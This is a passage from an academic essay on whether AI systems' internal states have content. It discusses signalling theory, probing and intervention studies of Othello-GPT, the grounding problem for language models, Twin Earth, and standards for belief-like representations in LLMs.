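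Chalmers thinks we will continue to need something like goals and models of the world, though he agrees that belief and desire may be poor categories for science, especially for AI systems, and expects researchers to refine them. In principle, someone could predict everything a chess program does from its algorithm, and Chalmers accepts that such predictions will often be better. But an explanation based on the algorithm would be hard for people to follow, wouldn't give the program's reasons, and might miss patterns. For example, two programs that share no code may both give up a queen because doing so wins the game, and a description of only their calculations would leave out this similarity.

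This is a good reason to keep talking about goals and representations, but not yet a reason to think that there is always a fact about what a state represents, since Egan and Schweizer can agree that such talk is useful. To answer them, Chalmers would have to show that this talk works so well because it describes something real.

### What would count as success

For someone with Fodor's aims, a theory succeeds if it states a condition C that gives the right content in every case without mentioning content. Piccinini would ask for less precision but more explanation, including of how contents can help cause behaviour and how thoughts can be about things that don't exist. He also thinks that whatever explains content is automatically sufficient for it. Mendelovici replies that this is true but doesn't help, because we still have to check that the theory has explained the content we notice in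 our own thoughts. For her, a theory succeeds only if its physical conditions are sufficient for that content and it is right about cases such as colour.

Davidson would be satisfied with good interpretations of particular people, which interpreters could keep improving, and would not expect a law. Burge would ask whether psychologists can explain perception in terms of accurate and inaccurate states, and he thinks they already do. Egan would want the correct mathematical account of a mechanism and a gloss that shows how the mechanism helps the creature see or move in its normal surroundings.

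The same explanation can meet some of these standards and fail others. For example, the chess program from the previous section chooses moves that raise an internal state tracking its chances of winning. Egan could count this as a full explanation. Fodor would still ask what makes the state about winning, and Mendelovici would ask whether the program experiences anything. An eliminativist would have to explain the program's moves just as well without saying that the state represents anything, and do the same for Ana and her umbrella.

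## Theories limited to perception, signals and closed game worlds

Most objections to a complete theory are strongest for human beliefs. Simpler cases, such as a cell in a frog's visual system, raise fewer difficulties, so some philosophers have developed theories that apply only to such cases. They hope to find conditions that give the right contents for these cases, whether or not the conditions can be extended to belief.

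### Perception and other states below the level of the person

In *A Mark of the Mental*, Neander offers her theory only for sensory and perceptual states. The restriction is natural because she bases content on what selection shaped a perceptual system to respond to, and perceptual systems respond only to things that are present and affect the senses.

Neander also wants her theory to fit the explanations scientists already give, which are unusually detailed for perception. Her main example is the toad. From the late 1960s, the biologist Jörg-Peter Ewert moved strips of cardboard past toads. They snapped at a strip moving lengthwise, as a worm does, but mostly ignored the same strip when it moved at right angles to its length. Ewert found cells in the toad's midbrain whose firing followed much the same pattern. He could change one feature of the strip at a time and see which ones affected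 the firing. Researchers can't study a concept like democracy this way, because they can't make a scene slightly more democratic while keeping everything else the same. Even so, limiting the theory to perception doesn't settle the dispute with Millikan, who can accept all of Ewert's results and still say that the cells represent food.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) covers more kinds of state than Neander's book, but only states below the level of the whole person, such as those of an edge detector. A person can usually report her beliefs, give reasons for them and be conscious of them. Any of these abilities might help determine what she believes, so a theory of belief might first have to explain consciousness or reasons. An edge detector has none of these abilities. We also have few intuitions about what such states represent, so Shea can judge claims about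 their content by how well those claims explain behaviour.

Shea calls his theory varitel semantics. As Harding summarises it, a component represents a property if it carries information about the property that helps explain how the system performs a task function. A task function is something the system does robustly and that evolution or learning has stabilised. Shea thinks that structural correspondence, as well as correlation, can give a state content. In a structural correspondence, the relations among a system's states mirror the relations among things in the world. For example, certain cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is at particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate each other. The links between the cells therefore mirror the layout of a maze, and the rat can use them to choose a route. Millière and Buckner note that structural correspondences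 are easy to find, so only those that the system's success depends on can determine content.

Correlation and correspondence play the same part in Shea's account, since each helps explain why the system succeeds at its task. Someone might object that the account is a list of theories instead of a single one, but it isn't clear why only one relation should be able to play this part.

Because learning can stabilise a task function, Shea's theory can apply to things that did not evolve, including Swampman once he begins to learn. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, think the same could be true of neural networks.

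### Skyrms's measure of a signal's content

In *Signals* (2010), Brian Skyrms applies information theory to a game that David Lewis described in the 1960s. A sender sees which state the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, and both benefit if the act suits the state. Suppose a monkey on lookout sees either a leopard or an eagle and gives call A or call B. The monkey below can climb a tree, the right response to a leopard, or hide in a bush, the right response to an eagle. At first the calls mean nothing. But if both monkeys tend to repeat whatever has worked, they can end up with one call for each predator, even though neither intended a call to mean anything.

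Skyrms says that a signal's content is how far it shifts the probability of each state. For a state S, the shift in bits is

log<sub>2</sub> [P(S | signal) / P(S)]

Suppose leopards and eagles are equally likely, and the lookout gives call A for every leopard and never for an eagle. Call A then raises the probability of a leopard from 0.5 to 1, a shift of log<sub>2</sub> 2, or one bit. It lowers the probability of an eagle to 0, a shift of minus infinity. The content of call A is the pair of shifts (1, −∞), with the leopard first, and the content of call B is (−∞, 1).

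Now suppose the lookout gives the wrong call one time in ten for each predator. Call A raises the probability of a leopard only to 0.9 and lowers the probability of an eagle to 0.1. The shifts are

log<sub>2</sub> (0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 0.85 and log<sub>2</sub> (0.1 / 0.5) ≈ −2.32

To find how much information the call carries in total, Skyrms averages the shifts, weighted by the new probabilities:

0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53 bits

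This is the same amount that Ana's unreliable rain-state carried. Calls A and B each carry a total of 0.53 bits, so only their pairs of shifts show that A makes a leopard more likely and B makes an eagle more likely.

Misrepresentation is harder to account for. If the lookout gives call A for an eagle, the call raises the probability of a leopard that isn't there, and Skyrms counts this as misinformation. But he also identifies the proposition a signal expresses by the states it rules out. When the lookout sometimes makes this mistake, call A rules out neither predator, so its content is only that there is a leopard or an eagle, which is true. If the lookout never made mistakes, call A would rule out eagles, but it would never be given for one. The call can't be false in either case, which is the disjunction problem again.

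Jonathan Birch made this objection in *Propositional Content in Signalling Systems* (2014). To answer it, he proposed that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which each state has its own signal. The noisy call A then means that there is a leopard, and it is false when the lookout gives it for an eagle. We can work out the nearest equilibrium in a model, where we know every payoff, but Birch admits that this is much harder for real animals.

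Skyrms's measure also applies to acts. If the monkey below always climbs when it hears the perfect call A, and climbs half the time overall, the call shifts the probability of climbing by one bit too. Nothing in this simple game settles whether call A means "there is a leopard" or "climb a tree", so the measure doesn't separate belief-like contents from desire-like ones. The measure also needs a list of states to start from. It doesn't answer Quine's question of whether the call means leopards or undetached leopard parts, which we avoided by leaving the parts off our list.

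### Harding's tests for neural networks

Researchers can run experiments on every part of a real neural network, unlike Skyrms's imaginary monkeys. Harding gives a test for each of her three criteria: information, use and misrepresentation. The first two tests are familiar. Researchers test for information with a probe, and they test for use by reducing that information while leaving everything else unchanged.

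Harding adds that the intervention must make the output worse in the way researchers expect. Suppose a network continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If researchers remove the information about whether the subject is singular, the two words should become about equally likely. If the network instead switched to "was" and "were" in the old proportions, they would have changed something else, presumably the tense.

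To test for misrepresentation, researchers take an input on which the network fails and change the activations so that they carry the correct information. If the activations had misrepresented the property, the output should improve. In Harding's example, a network classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers would change the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, then check whether the network becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

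No experiment meets these standards exactly. Researchers don't know how the rest of the network reads the information, so Harding recommends testing with many different probes. They also can't check that everything else has stayed the same, which would require a probe for every other property.

Harding's account makes representation relative to a task that the researchers specify. Yetman thinks this is acceptable for her purposes but that a general theory should avoid it. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper about concepts of representation in several sciences, suggests why it may be hard to avoid. Its example is a brain area that responds both to faces and to objects that look like faces. We can call the response to these objects a mistake only if we assume that the area's task is to detect faces. So we may need to know what a system is supposed to do before we can say that one of its states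 is wrong, and this is easiest to know in a game with fixed rules.

### Othello-GPT

Othello is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. A player must place a disc so that it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can change many squares. Knowing which moves are legal requires knowing what is on the board.

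Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in games of Othello. They gave it each game as a list of squares, such as E3 or F4. They did not give it the rules or show it a board, and nothing in its input indicated that B4 is next to C4. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To test whether it had memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never opened with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02 per cent.

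To test for information, they trained probes to work out from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which compute only weighted sums of the activations, were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time, while slightly more complex, nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer. The same kind of nonlinear probe was wrong at least 25 per cent of the time on a network with random weights, so evidently the probe had not just worked out the board for itself, and training had made the state of the board much easier to read.

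The researchers tested whether the network uses the board information the probe reads by changing that information. If the probe read E6 as white, for example, they adjusted the activations until it read E6 as black, then let the network finish its prediction. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. In 1,000 positions that legal play could produce, the adjustment cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 that no legal game could reach, it cut the average from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network uses the information, and an adjustment that badly disturbed the other squares would probably have produced more errors.

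The flipping experiments also show that misrepresentation affects the network's predictions as one would expect. After the adjustment, the network's activations indicate that E6 is black when the moves so far have made it white, and the network predicts moves that would be legal if E6 were black. Harding's test would instead start from a mistake the network makes without intervention and try to correct it. This network makes only one mistake in 10,000 predictions, so it offers few to study, but another version that Li and colleagues trained on championship games was wrong 5.17 per cent of the time and would provide many more.

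### What the squares represent

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. A linear probe for black, white and empty was right only about 75 per cent of the time, but one for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent was right up to 99.6 per cent of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg could also change the network's representation of the board by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the added vector, and erasing a disc left 0.02, against 2.73.

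Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out a disc's colour from its owner, so the activations carry information about both. Ownership seems the better candidate for what they represent because the rest of the network can read it more easily. If we had insisted on colour and on linear probes, we would have wrongly concluded that the network misrepresents about a quarter of the squares. *Use and usability* makes the related point that what counts as an error can depend on the format in which we assume a system can use its information.

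But the format won't always settle what a network represents. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could say that the neuron represents distance nonlinearly, or that it represents the square of the distance linearly. This is a mild case of indeterminacy, since anyone who knows one quantity can calculate the other.

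It is harder to say whether Othello-GPT represents a board at all. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the list of moves, together with the rules, determines a unique board at each step. Any state that correlates perfectly with the board therefore also correlates perfectly with some complicated property of the list, and the list is all that the network receives. The network did respond sensibly to the altered boards that no legal game could reach, which is some evidence against the view that its activations just represent which legal game has been played. But each square's state might still represent a property of the list, such as which player the moves so far have left in possession of that square. The difference may not matter for Othello, which doesn't need a physical board, but it would matter for a network that tracked rain, because rain is more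 than a pattern in weather reports.

### A board made of local rules

Later research suggests that Othello-GPT doesn't always rely on its whole board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes has all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it has the board right, and that this happens more often towards the end. This doesn't fit the usual account, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) draws from earlier research, that the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so the network may be using a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. Changing its internal board still works at that stage, leaving 0.112 errors compared with 1.988, so the network apparently uses both the shortcut and the board.

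Millière and Buckner report a 2024 finding that Othello-GPT has learned a "bag of heuristics" rather than one compact procedure for working out the board. The model combines many independent local rules, which sometimes conflict, into a prediction that is usually right. One such rule might apply only when someone has just played A4 and the discs next to it belong to the opponent.

This evidence is compatible with Othello-GPT having states that represent squares. A person might keep track of a real board with a hundred rules of thumb and still know what is on E6. But the evidence counts against saying that the network represents the rules of Othello, since no part of it need correspond to the general rule about trapping discs. Millière and Buckner also see no evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to try out future moves. A theory of its content could therefore assign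 contents to its states for particular squares without treating it as a player who understands the game.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied a similar gap between good predictions and a coherent model in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). If two lists of moves lead to the same position, a network with a coherent model of the game should allow the same continuations after both. They applied tests based on this idea to several networks, including one trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The taxi network nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by its routes contained streets that don't exist, and it did much worse when forced to take detours.

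More recent evidence favours the view that networks do learn the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different kinds on Othello. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without labelled examples, and find that the models learned very similar features. They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier studies provided. It makes it less likely that a representation of the board is a quirk of one network, but it mainly concerns whether networks carry information about the board rather than whether they use it. Landau and Keren argue that similarity between networks can't by itself determine what they represent, because networks that organise information in the same way could all be tracking the same mere correlate. The flipping experiments are more useful for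 determining what networks represent, even though they involved only one kind of network.

### What makes these cases manageable

Researchers who study Othello-GPT always know the correct board state, because a short program can work it out from any list of moves. They can therefore label millions of examples for their probes and recognise every error. Ewert similarly knew the size and direction of each strip he showed his toads. Labelling sentences by whether they describe a just decision would be much harder, because people disagree about which decisions are just.

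There are also few possible contents, since each square is empty or holds one of two kinds of disc, and there are only 60 squares on which to move. After flipping E6, researchers can check the other 63 squares, which makes Harding's requirement to leave everything else unchanged fairly practical. There is no comparable list of contents to check for a network that processes ordinary language. An intervention meant to change what it represents about rain might also change what it represents about umbrellas, floods or the writer's mood, and researchers might not think to check those.

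Finally, Othello-GPT has a clear task. Li and colleagues trained it only to predict moves, and the rules settle which moves are legal. Even a small change in the task can affect which information a network uses. The version trained on random games relied mainly on the squares that made a move legal, while the version trained on championship games also relied on many others, presumably because good players choose moves for strategic reasons. A chatbot's training rewards several things, such as predicting text, following instructions and pleasing the people who rate its answers. If these favour different contents for the same state, a defender of a theory like Shea's has to say which task matters or accept that the state has no single content.

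## What language models represent beyond text

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in human-written text. Some of that text is about rain, and a good model can explain how rain forms and when to take an umbrella. But a model trained only on text has no sensors that respond to rain. Philosophers disagree about whether any of its internal states are about rain itself or only about the word "rain" and the words that tend to appear near it.

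*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference abstract, considers whether the best existing theories of representation apply to such networks unchanged, apply only after important changes, or whether networks need a theory of their own. It gives two reasons to doubt that existing theories apply unchanged. First, they require a state to have causal or informational links with the world, whereas a language model has direct links only with things people have produced, such as texts and photos. Second, most of them rely on natural selection to give the state its function, and natural selection has not acted on language models. Training might give states their functions instead, but it is unclear whether training is the right kind of learning.

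### The grounding problem

The worry about text is older than language models. In 1990, Stevan Harnad imagined a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. The learner can look up characters and find other characters, but never learns what things they stand for. Harnad thought that AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols according to rules, were in the same position.

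Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise the problem again for neural networks, which compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of symbols. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. Four of them connect a representation to sensory or motor representations, to other words, to a body of knowledge, or to the usage that speakers have agreed on. None of these connections is enough. If we link the word "rain" to a stored picture of rain, for example, we still have to explain what makes the picture a picture of rain. The fifth, referential grounding, connects the representation to the thing itself, and Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this is the kind that matters. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

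Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a model with grounded states would understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding matters a good deal to a theory of content, because content doesn't require understanding. Nobody thinks a cell in a frog's visual system understands flies, but the cell can still be about something and can be wrong.

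### Existing theories as they stand

Goldstein and Levinstein give the best case for applying existing theories to language models with little change. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they go through the main physical theories of representation and argue that language models satisfy the key conditions of each.

For informational theories, Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments with probes. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could read the locations of cities and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2 models, and that some individual neurons reliably encoded position or time. For causal theories, Goldstein and Levinstein cite interventions on states that encode grammatical number and other features. Other researchers have traced chains of such states in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the model activates features for a rhyming word before it writes the line ending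 in that word, and that the same core features respond to a concept in English, French and Chinese.

Structural theories require relations among internal states to mirror relations among the things represented. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 grids of 0s containing a single 1, along with words for the 1's direction. After seeing examples of only northerly and easterly directions, GPT-3 could also answer questions about south and west. Teleosemantic theories require selection. Goldstein and Levinstein compare training with evolution, since training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error much as evolution keeps the traits that help organisms reproduce. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while changes to weights are not, because both processes set a standard for working normally.

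Fodor also required representations to interact the way beliefs do in ordinary reasoning, and the evidence that language models meet this condition is mixed. Some models that have learned a fact in the form "A is B" fail to use it in the form "B is A". Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge such failures. They also acknowledge that a robot vacuum cleaner meets some of their conditions to some degree, but they think language models meet them to a higher degree.

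This evidence makes it hard to deny that language models have representations of some kind, but it is weaker evidence that those representations are about anything other than text. Whether a noun is singular is a fact about language. Cities that are close together presumably also appear in similar sentences, so a state that carries information about where cities are also carries information about the sentences. Yetman, whose conditions for representation in language models resemble Goldstein and Levinstein's, stays neutral about whether models represent the world or only features of text.

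### Contact with the world through text

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the first obstacle with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands talk by telegraph, and a very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it learns which messages usually follow which. Then it cuts the cable and replies to one person while posing as the other. Its messages about coconuts seem sensible, but Bender and Koller think it doesn't know they are about coconuts.

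Goldstein and Levinstein find it unclear what the octopus can represent. But they point out that the world affects language models indirectly, since cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the models. They add that a causal theory of content has to allow for several kinds of link. For example, a barometer can represent a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading. A drop in air pressure causes both.

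A long causal chain may not carry much information, however. Iwan Williams (2025; not the J. R. G. Williams discussed earlier) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that people often write about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional. The word "rain" in a novel is almost no evidence of the weather where the novelist was writing. This is a serious problem for the idea that a model's state represents rain because it correlates with rain nearby, but it is less serious for representations of lasting facts. If Poland's capital had been Kraków for the past century, people would have written different sentences and the model would have learned different associations. So its states can carry information about which city is the capital even if they carry none about today's weather.

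According to the conference abstract, any theory that relies on such indirect links must also show that the model's states are about the world, not just about human representations of it. This resembles the distality problem, where a frog's cell might represent either the fly or the spot on the retina. In a language model, people's beliefs and sentences are extra links in the chain from the world to the model's state, and each is another candidate for what the state represents.

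### Twin Earth

If content depends on links with the world, two systems could be identical inside and still have different thoughts. Hilary Putnam argued for this view, now called externalism, with a story he published in 1975. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different chemical that looks and tastes the same as H<sub>2</sub>O. When Ana thinks that there is water in the ocean, her thought is about H<sub>2</sub>O. Her duplicate on Twin Earth has a thought about XYZ, even if neither knows any chemistry.

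The same thought experiment applies to language models. Suppose that nobody on either planet has analysed the liquid yet, and that the two planets' writings match letter for letter. If engineers on both planets train a model in exactly the same way, the two models will have identical weights. According to an externalist who accepts indirect links, one model has states about H<sub>2</sub>O and the other has states about XYZ. Studying the weights and activations alone could not show which liquid a model's states were about.

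Chalmers suggests three ways for researchers to deal with this. First, they could include facts about the environment among the facts they start from when interpreting a system, though it isn't obvious in advance how to specify these facts, and some may be unknown. Second, they could look only for narrow content, the kind that depends on a system's internal states alone. Chalmers has argued elsewhere that every mental state has narrow content as well as the wide content that depends on its surroundings. The narrow content that Ana and her duplicate share explains why they both go to the tap when they are thirsty. Third, researchers could combine the two approaches, using facts about the environment where they are available and fairly narrow descriptions elsewhere. For example, an interpreter could report a thought about "the clear liquid around here" instead of one about water, usually without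 losing much explanatory power.

These are good ways to handle Twin Earth, but they don't remove the worry that a text-only model represents only words. Such a model has no obvious "around here", since the liquid near its data centre has no special connection to what it has learned. A better description might be "the clear liquid that the writers of these texts drink". But someone who thinks the model represents only words will ask why its internal states should mean that rather than "the word that often follows 'a glass of'". We can use narrow content to say what the two models have in common only after we have settled whether their states represent anything beyond text.

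### Borrowed names and invented names

Externalism may also help the case for language models, because people often refer to things they know little about. Suppose Ana knows only that Lully was a composer, and wrongly believes he was English. She can still ask when Lully died. On Saul Kripke's account, her use of the name refers to Lully because a chain of speakers connects it to the occasion when someone first gave him the name. Millière and Buckner describe how Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen extend this account to language models. Models learn names from people who were already using them to refer, so the models' words could refer to the same things, provided the models count as part of our linguistic community.

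Kripke also required a speaker to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person she learned it from, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Steffen Koch replies that a model's design can stand in for the intention, since engineers build models to continue the patterns in their training data. Jessica Pepp drops this requirement and argues that mechanical repetition is enough. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald treat a model as a cultural technology whose output gets its meaning from the human writing it draws on.

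None of these replies explains how a model could refer to something that nobody has named before, which Lederman and Mahowald call the novel reference problem. For example, a model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and invent a name for one part of it. No earlier speaker used that name for that part, so there is no reference to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald respond with interpretationism, the view that the model intends the name to refer to that part if this intention best explains its behaviour. Pepp suggests something simpler, a basic ability to have an object in mind, which might not require beliefs or intentions.

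Lederman and Mahowald's solution implies that a model that invents names has intentions, and whether its goals are stable enough for this is a separate dispute. Pepp's suggestion avoids that dispute but leaves unexplained what it is for a model to have an object in mind, which is much the same as asking what its internal states represent. Inherited reference doesn't answer this question either, because it is a theory about the words a model produces. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a person who pronounces French sentences without knowing any French, where what the sentences mean is a separate question from what she believes.

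### What training selects for

According to a theory that relies on function, a model's states represent the world only if training selected them for tracking it. Patrick Butlin doubted in 2021 that training on next-word prediction could select states for this. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model's output counts as good if it matches the next token in the text, whether or not the text is true. The process therefore doesn't discourage the model from continuing a sentence falsely when that is the most likely continuation.

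Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world can be a means of predicting words. Some grasp of physics, for example, would make it easier to predict the next word of a physics textbook. Adam Shai and colleagues have found evidence of a similar process on a small scale. They trained transformers to predict sequences of symbols generated by a system with hidden states. The transformers' activations came to encode how probable each hidden state was given the symbols so far, although the hidden states never appeared in the training data.

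Pretraining could therefore plausibly select for states that track something other than text. But predicting text doesn't always require tracking the world, and a model might predict sentences about Poland from other sentences about Poland without tracking the country. Means and ends are also reversed compared with the frog's case. On Neander's account, the frog responds to the spot on its retina as a means of responding to prey, whereas a pretrained model may track the world only as a means of predicting text.

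Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of the model's answers and choose the one they prefer. Engineers train a second network to predict these preferences, then use its scores to adjust the model. The raters may be instructed to prefer answers that are honest as well as helpful, so an answer can lose because it is false. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this can give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. Most of these states probably existed before the raters saw any answers, but that by itself doesn't prevent them from gaining this function later. Feathers probably evolved before flight and acquired a new function afterward.

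On this view, a model can represent things beyond text without image input, and adding image input doesn't guarantee that it will. A text-only model can have states with the right function, while a network that learns to match images with captions may only be learning which images and captions occur together. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that since 2023 models have become more multimodal and are more often part of systems that use tools. These changes give models more contact with the world but don't by themselves establish what function their states have.

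Iwan Williams gives an example of the difference that the later training could make. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, hardly anyone hears about it for a while, and a model still names Warsaw as the capital. The answer is a success if the model's task is to predict what people write, because most people would still write "Warsaw", but a failure if its task is to give correct answers.

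But the example also exposes a weakness in Coelho Mollo and Millière's answer. Raters who had missed the news would prefer "Warsaw" too, so their feedback would reward the answer they believed. The process therefore favours agreement with raters' beliefs as well as truth, and the two usually coincide because raters are usually right. According to the conference abstract, a theory must show that states of the world guide the selection, not merely human representations of them. As with the frog's prey, appealing to selection doesn't settle which property the state represents. The argument for worldly content would be stronger if the feedback didn't depend on anyone's opinion, for example if engineers ran the programs a model wrote and rewarded it for those that worked.

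### Structures a model exploits

Some researchers hope to avoid the problem of text by appealing to structure. For example, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared activations in several text-only models with a standard map of how colours look to people. Terms for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, though the match was modest.

Iwan Williams argues that such a match isn't enough. Distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but the asteroids would have nothing to do with how the frog catches flies. A more likely problem with language models is that a structure in the world matches a structure in people's writing, and the model uses only the one in the writing. If people tend to write about similar colours in similar ways, a model that has learned how they use colour words will show the same pattern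 as one that represents colours.

He therefore asks two questions about any structure found inside a model. The first is whether the model's later processing is sensitive to the relations that make up the structure. Jack Merullo and colleagues found some evidence of such sensitivity when they studied how models name capital cities. At certain layers, the model adds a vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, the model often produced their capitals, such as Beijing for China, or moved towards them. In 37 per cent of cases, the vector had no effect.

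The other question is whether the model succeeds because its structure matches the world's. To test this, Iwan Williams proposes varying the match with the world and the match with people's writing separately, which is possible where the writing and the world differ. For example, people may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, the capital. Researchers could adjust the geometry of the model's activations towards the real pairs of countries and capitals, then towards the pairs mentioned together most often, and see which adjustment improves the model's answers more.

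An experiment by Yida Chen and colleagues comes close to this. They moved two models' activations away from the values that matched a city's real latitude and longitude, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Moving the activations closer to the real values helped only slightly. But the researchers didn't test a rival structure based on word patterns. They also scored the answers by whether they were true. On Iwan Williams's view, they should have scored them by how probable the text was, because these models had only been trained to predict text.

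The result could depend on how we score the model. An adjustment towards Canberra has an advantage from the start if we score true answers, but an adjustment towards Sydney may do better if we score likely text. To choose the right score, we have to know what training selected the model to do. Structural correspondence therefore gives researchers another kind of evidence, but they still face the dispute about training.

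### A theory of their own

Given these difficulties, we might conclude that networks need a new kind of theory because they are a new kind of thing. The conference abstract recommends trying to develop one but explains why this may be difficult. If the new theory appeals to causal or informational links and to selection, it is a modified version of an existing theory. If it appeals to neither, we lose the reason for studying networks with methods from cognitive science, since those methods were designed for the familiar kind of representation.

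The proposals so far mostly support this worry. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) defends a "de-anthropocentrized" externalism, on the grounds that philosophers developed externalist theories from too narrow a range of cases. The result is still externalism, without the parts that suit only humans. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill propose a larger change. According to Millière and Buckner, Piantadosi and Hill explain the meanings of a model's concepts by the roles those concepts play in relation to one another, without requiring reference to the world. This works well for "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", which refer to nothing we could point at. But conceptual role theories predate language models and have familiar problems, such as explaining how roles alone could make a sentence true or false.

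A more unusual possibility is that language models represent what people think and say. According to the abstract, this is the option left if we cannot adapt existing theories, and explanations of AI systems would then differ fundamentally from those in cognitive science. This view could still use the same two ingredients, since a model's states carry information about human opinion and training may have selected them for doing so, but the kind of thing they represent would be new. While the news from Poland was still spreading, a thought log based on this view would contain the true entry "people call Warsaw the capital", whereas one based on Coelho Mollo and Millière's view would contain the false entry "Warsaw is the capital".

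## Theories limited to belief and degrees of belief

Even if we know that a language model's state is about Warsaw and not just about what people write about Warsaw, we still need to know whether the model believes that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, wants it to be, or is only supposing so for a story. Among theories limited to one attitude, those about belief are the most developed, mainly because a belief is correct if it is true, and researchers can check facts such as Paris being in France without relying on the model. Goals have no such outside standard. Chalmers notes that probes apply to belief-like attitudes, but that it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals without independent information about the system's goals.

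Because truth is an outside standard, economists can also pay people to reveal their degrees of belief. Suppose Ana announces a credence of x that it will rain. Under a rule called the Brier score, she receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If her real credence is p, her expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²) = 1 − p + 2px − x²

This is largest when x = p, so she does best by announcing the credence she really has.

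Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive the money from a bet and might not care about it. But researchers can see all of a model's activations, change any of them, and start every conversation with no memory of the last. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, a way it marks a sentence as true or false and uses that mark to generate text.

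They leave open whether current models have one. Some sceptics think language models can't, because they only predict the next word. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, since it treats what training rewarded as a full description of what the trained system does. Similarly, natural selection rewarded our ancestors for reproducing, but people still keep track of the truth about many things.

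### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein's first standard is accuracy, meaning that a probe's readings should be mostly true on questions the model ought to get right. These must be easy questions with settled answers, just as someone interpreting Karl would start with the weather and not with monetary policy. The two considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, which would be closer to Lewis's principle of charity, but decided against it because reasonableness is harder to test and explains less about why models succeed.

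But if we use only settled questions, many other properties will coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most Westerners, and a probe may have learned to detect one of these instead. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements in an earlier paper, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. Guessing would do about as well if half the statements were true, so those probes hadn't detected truth.

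The second standard, coherence, concerns how the readings fit together. Suppose a probe gives a credence of 0.9 for "Paris is in France" and 0.6 for "Paris is not in France". These should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.5. If we subtract 0.25 from each, we get 0.65 and 0.35, which do add up to 1. We can compare the two pairs by adding up the squared distances from the truth, where a lower score is better:

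| | Credences 0.9 and 0.6 | Credences 0.65 and 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| If Paris is in France | 0.1² + 0.6² = 0.37 | 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245 |
| If Paris is not in France | 0.9² + 0.4² = 0.97 | 0.65² + 0.65² = 0.845 |

The coherent pair of credences gets a better accuracy score whether the claim about Paris's location is true or false. So either the model's credences are less accurate than they could easily be, or the probe isn't measuring its credences.

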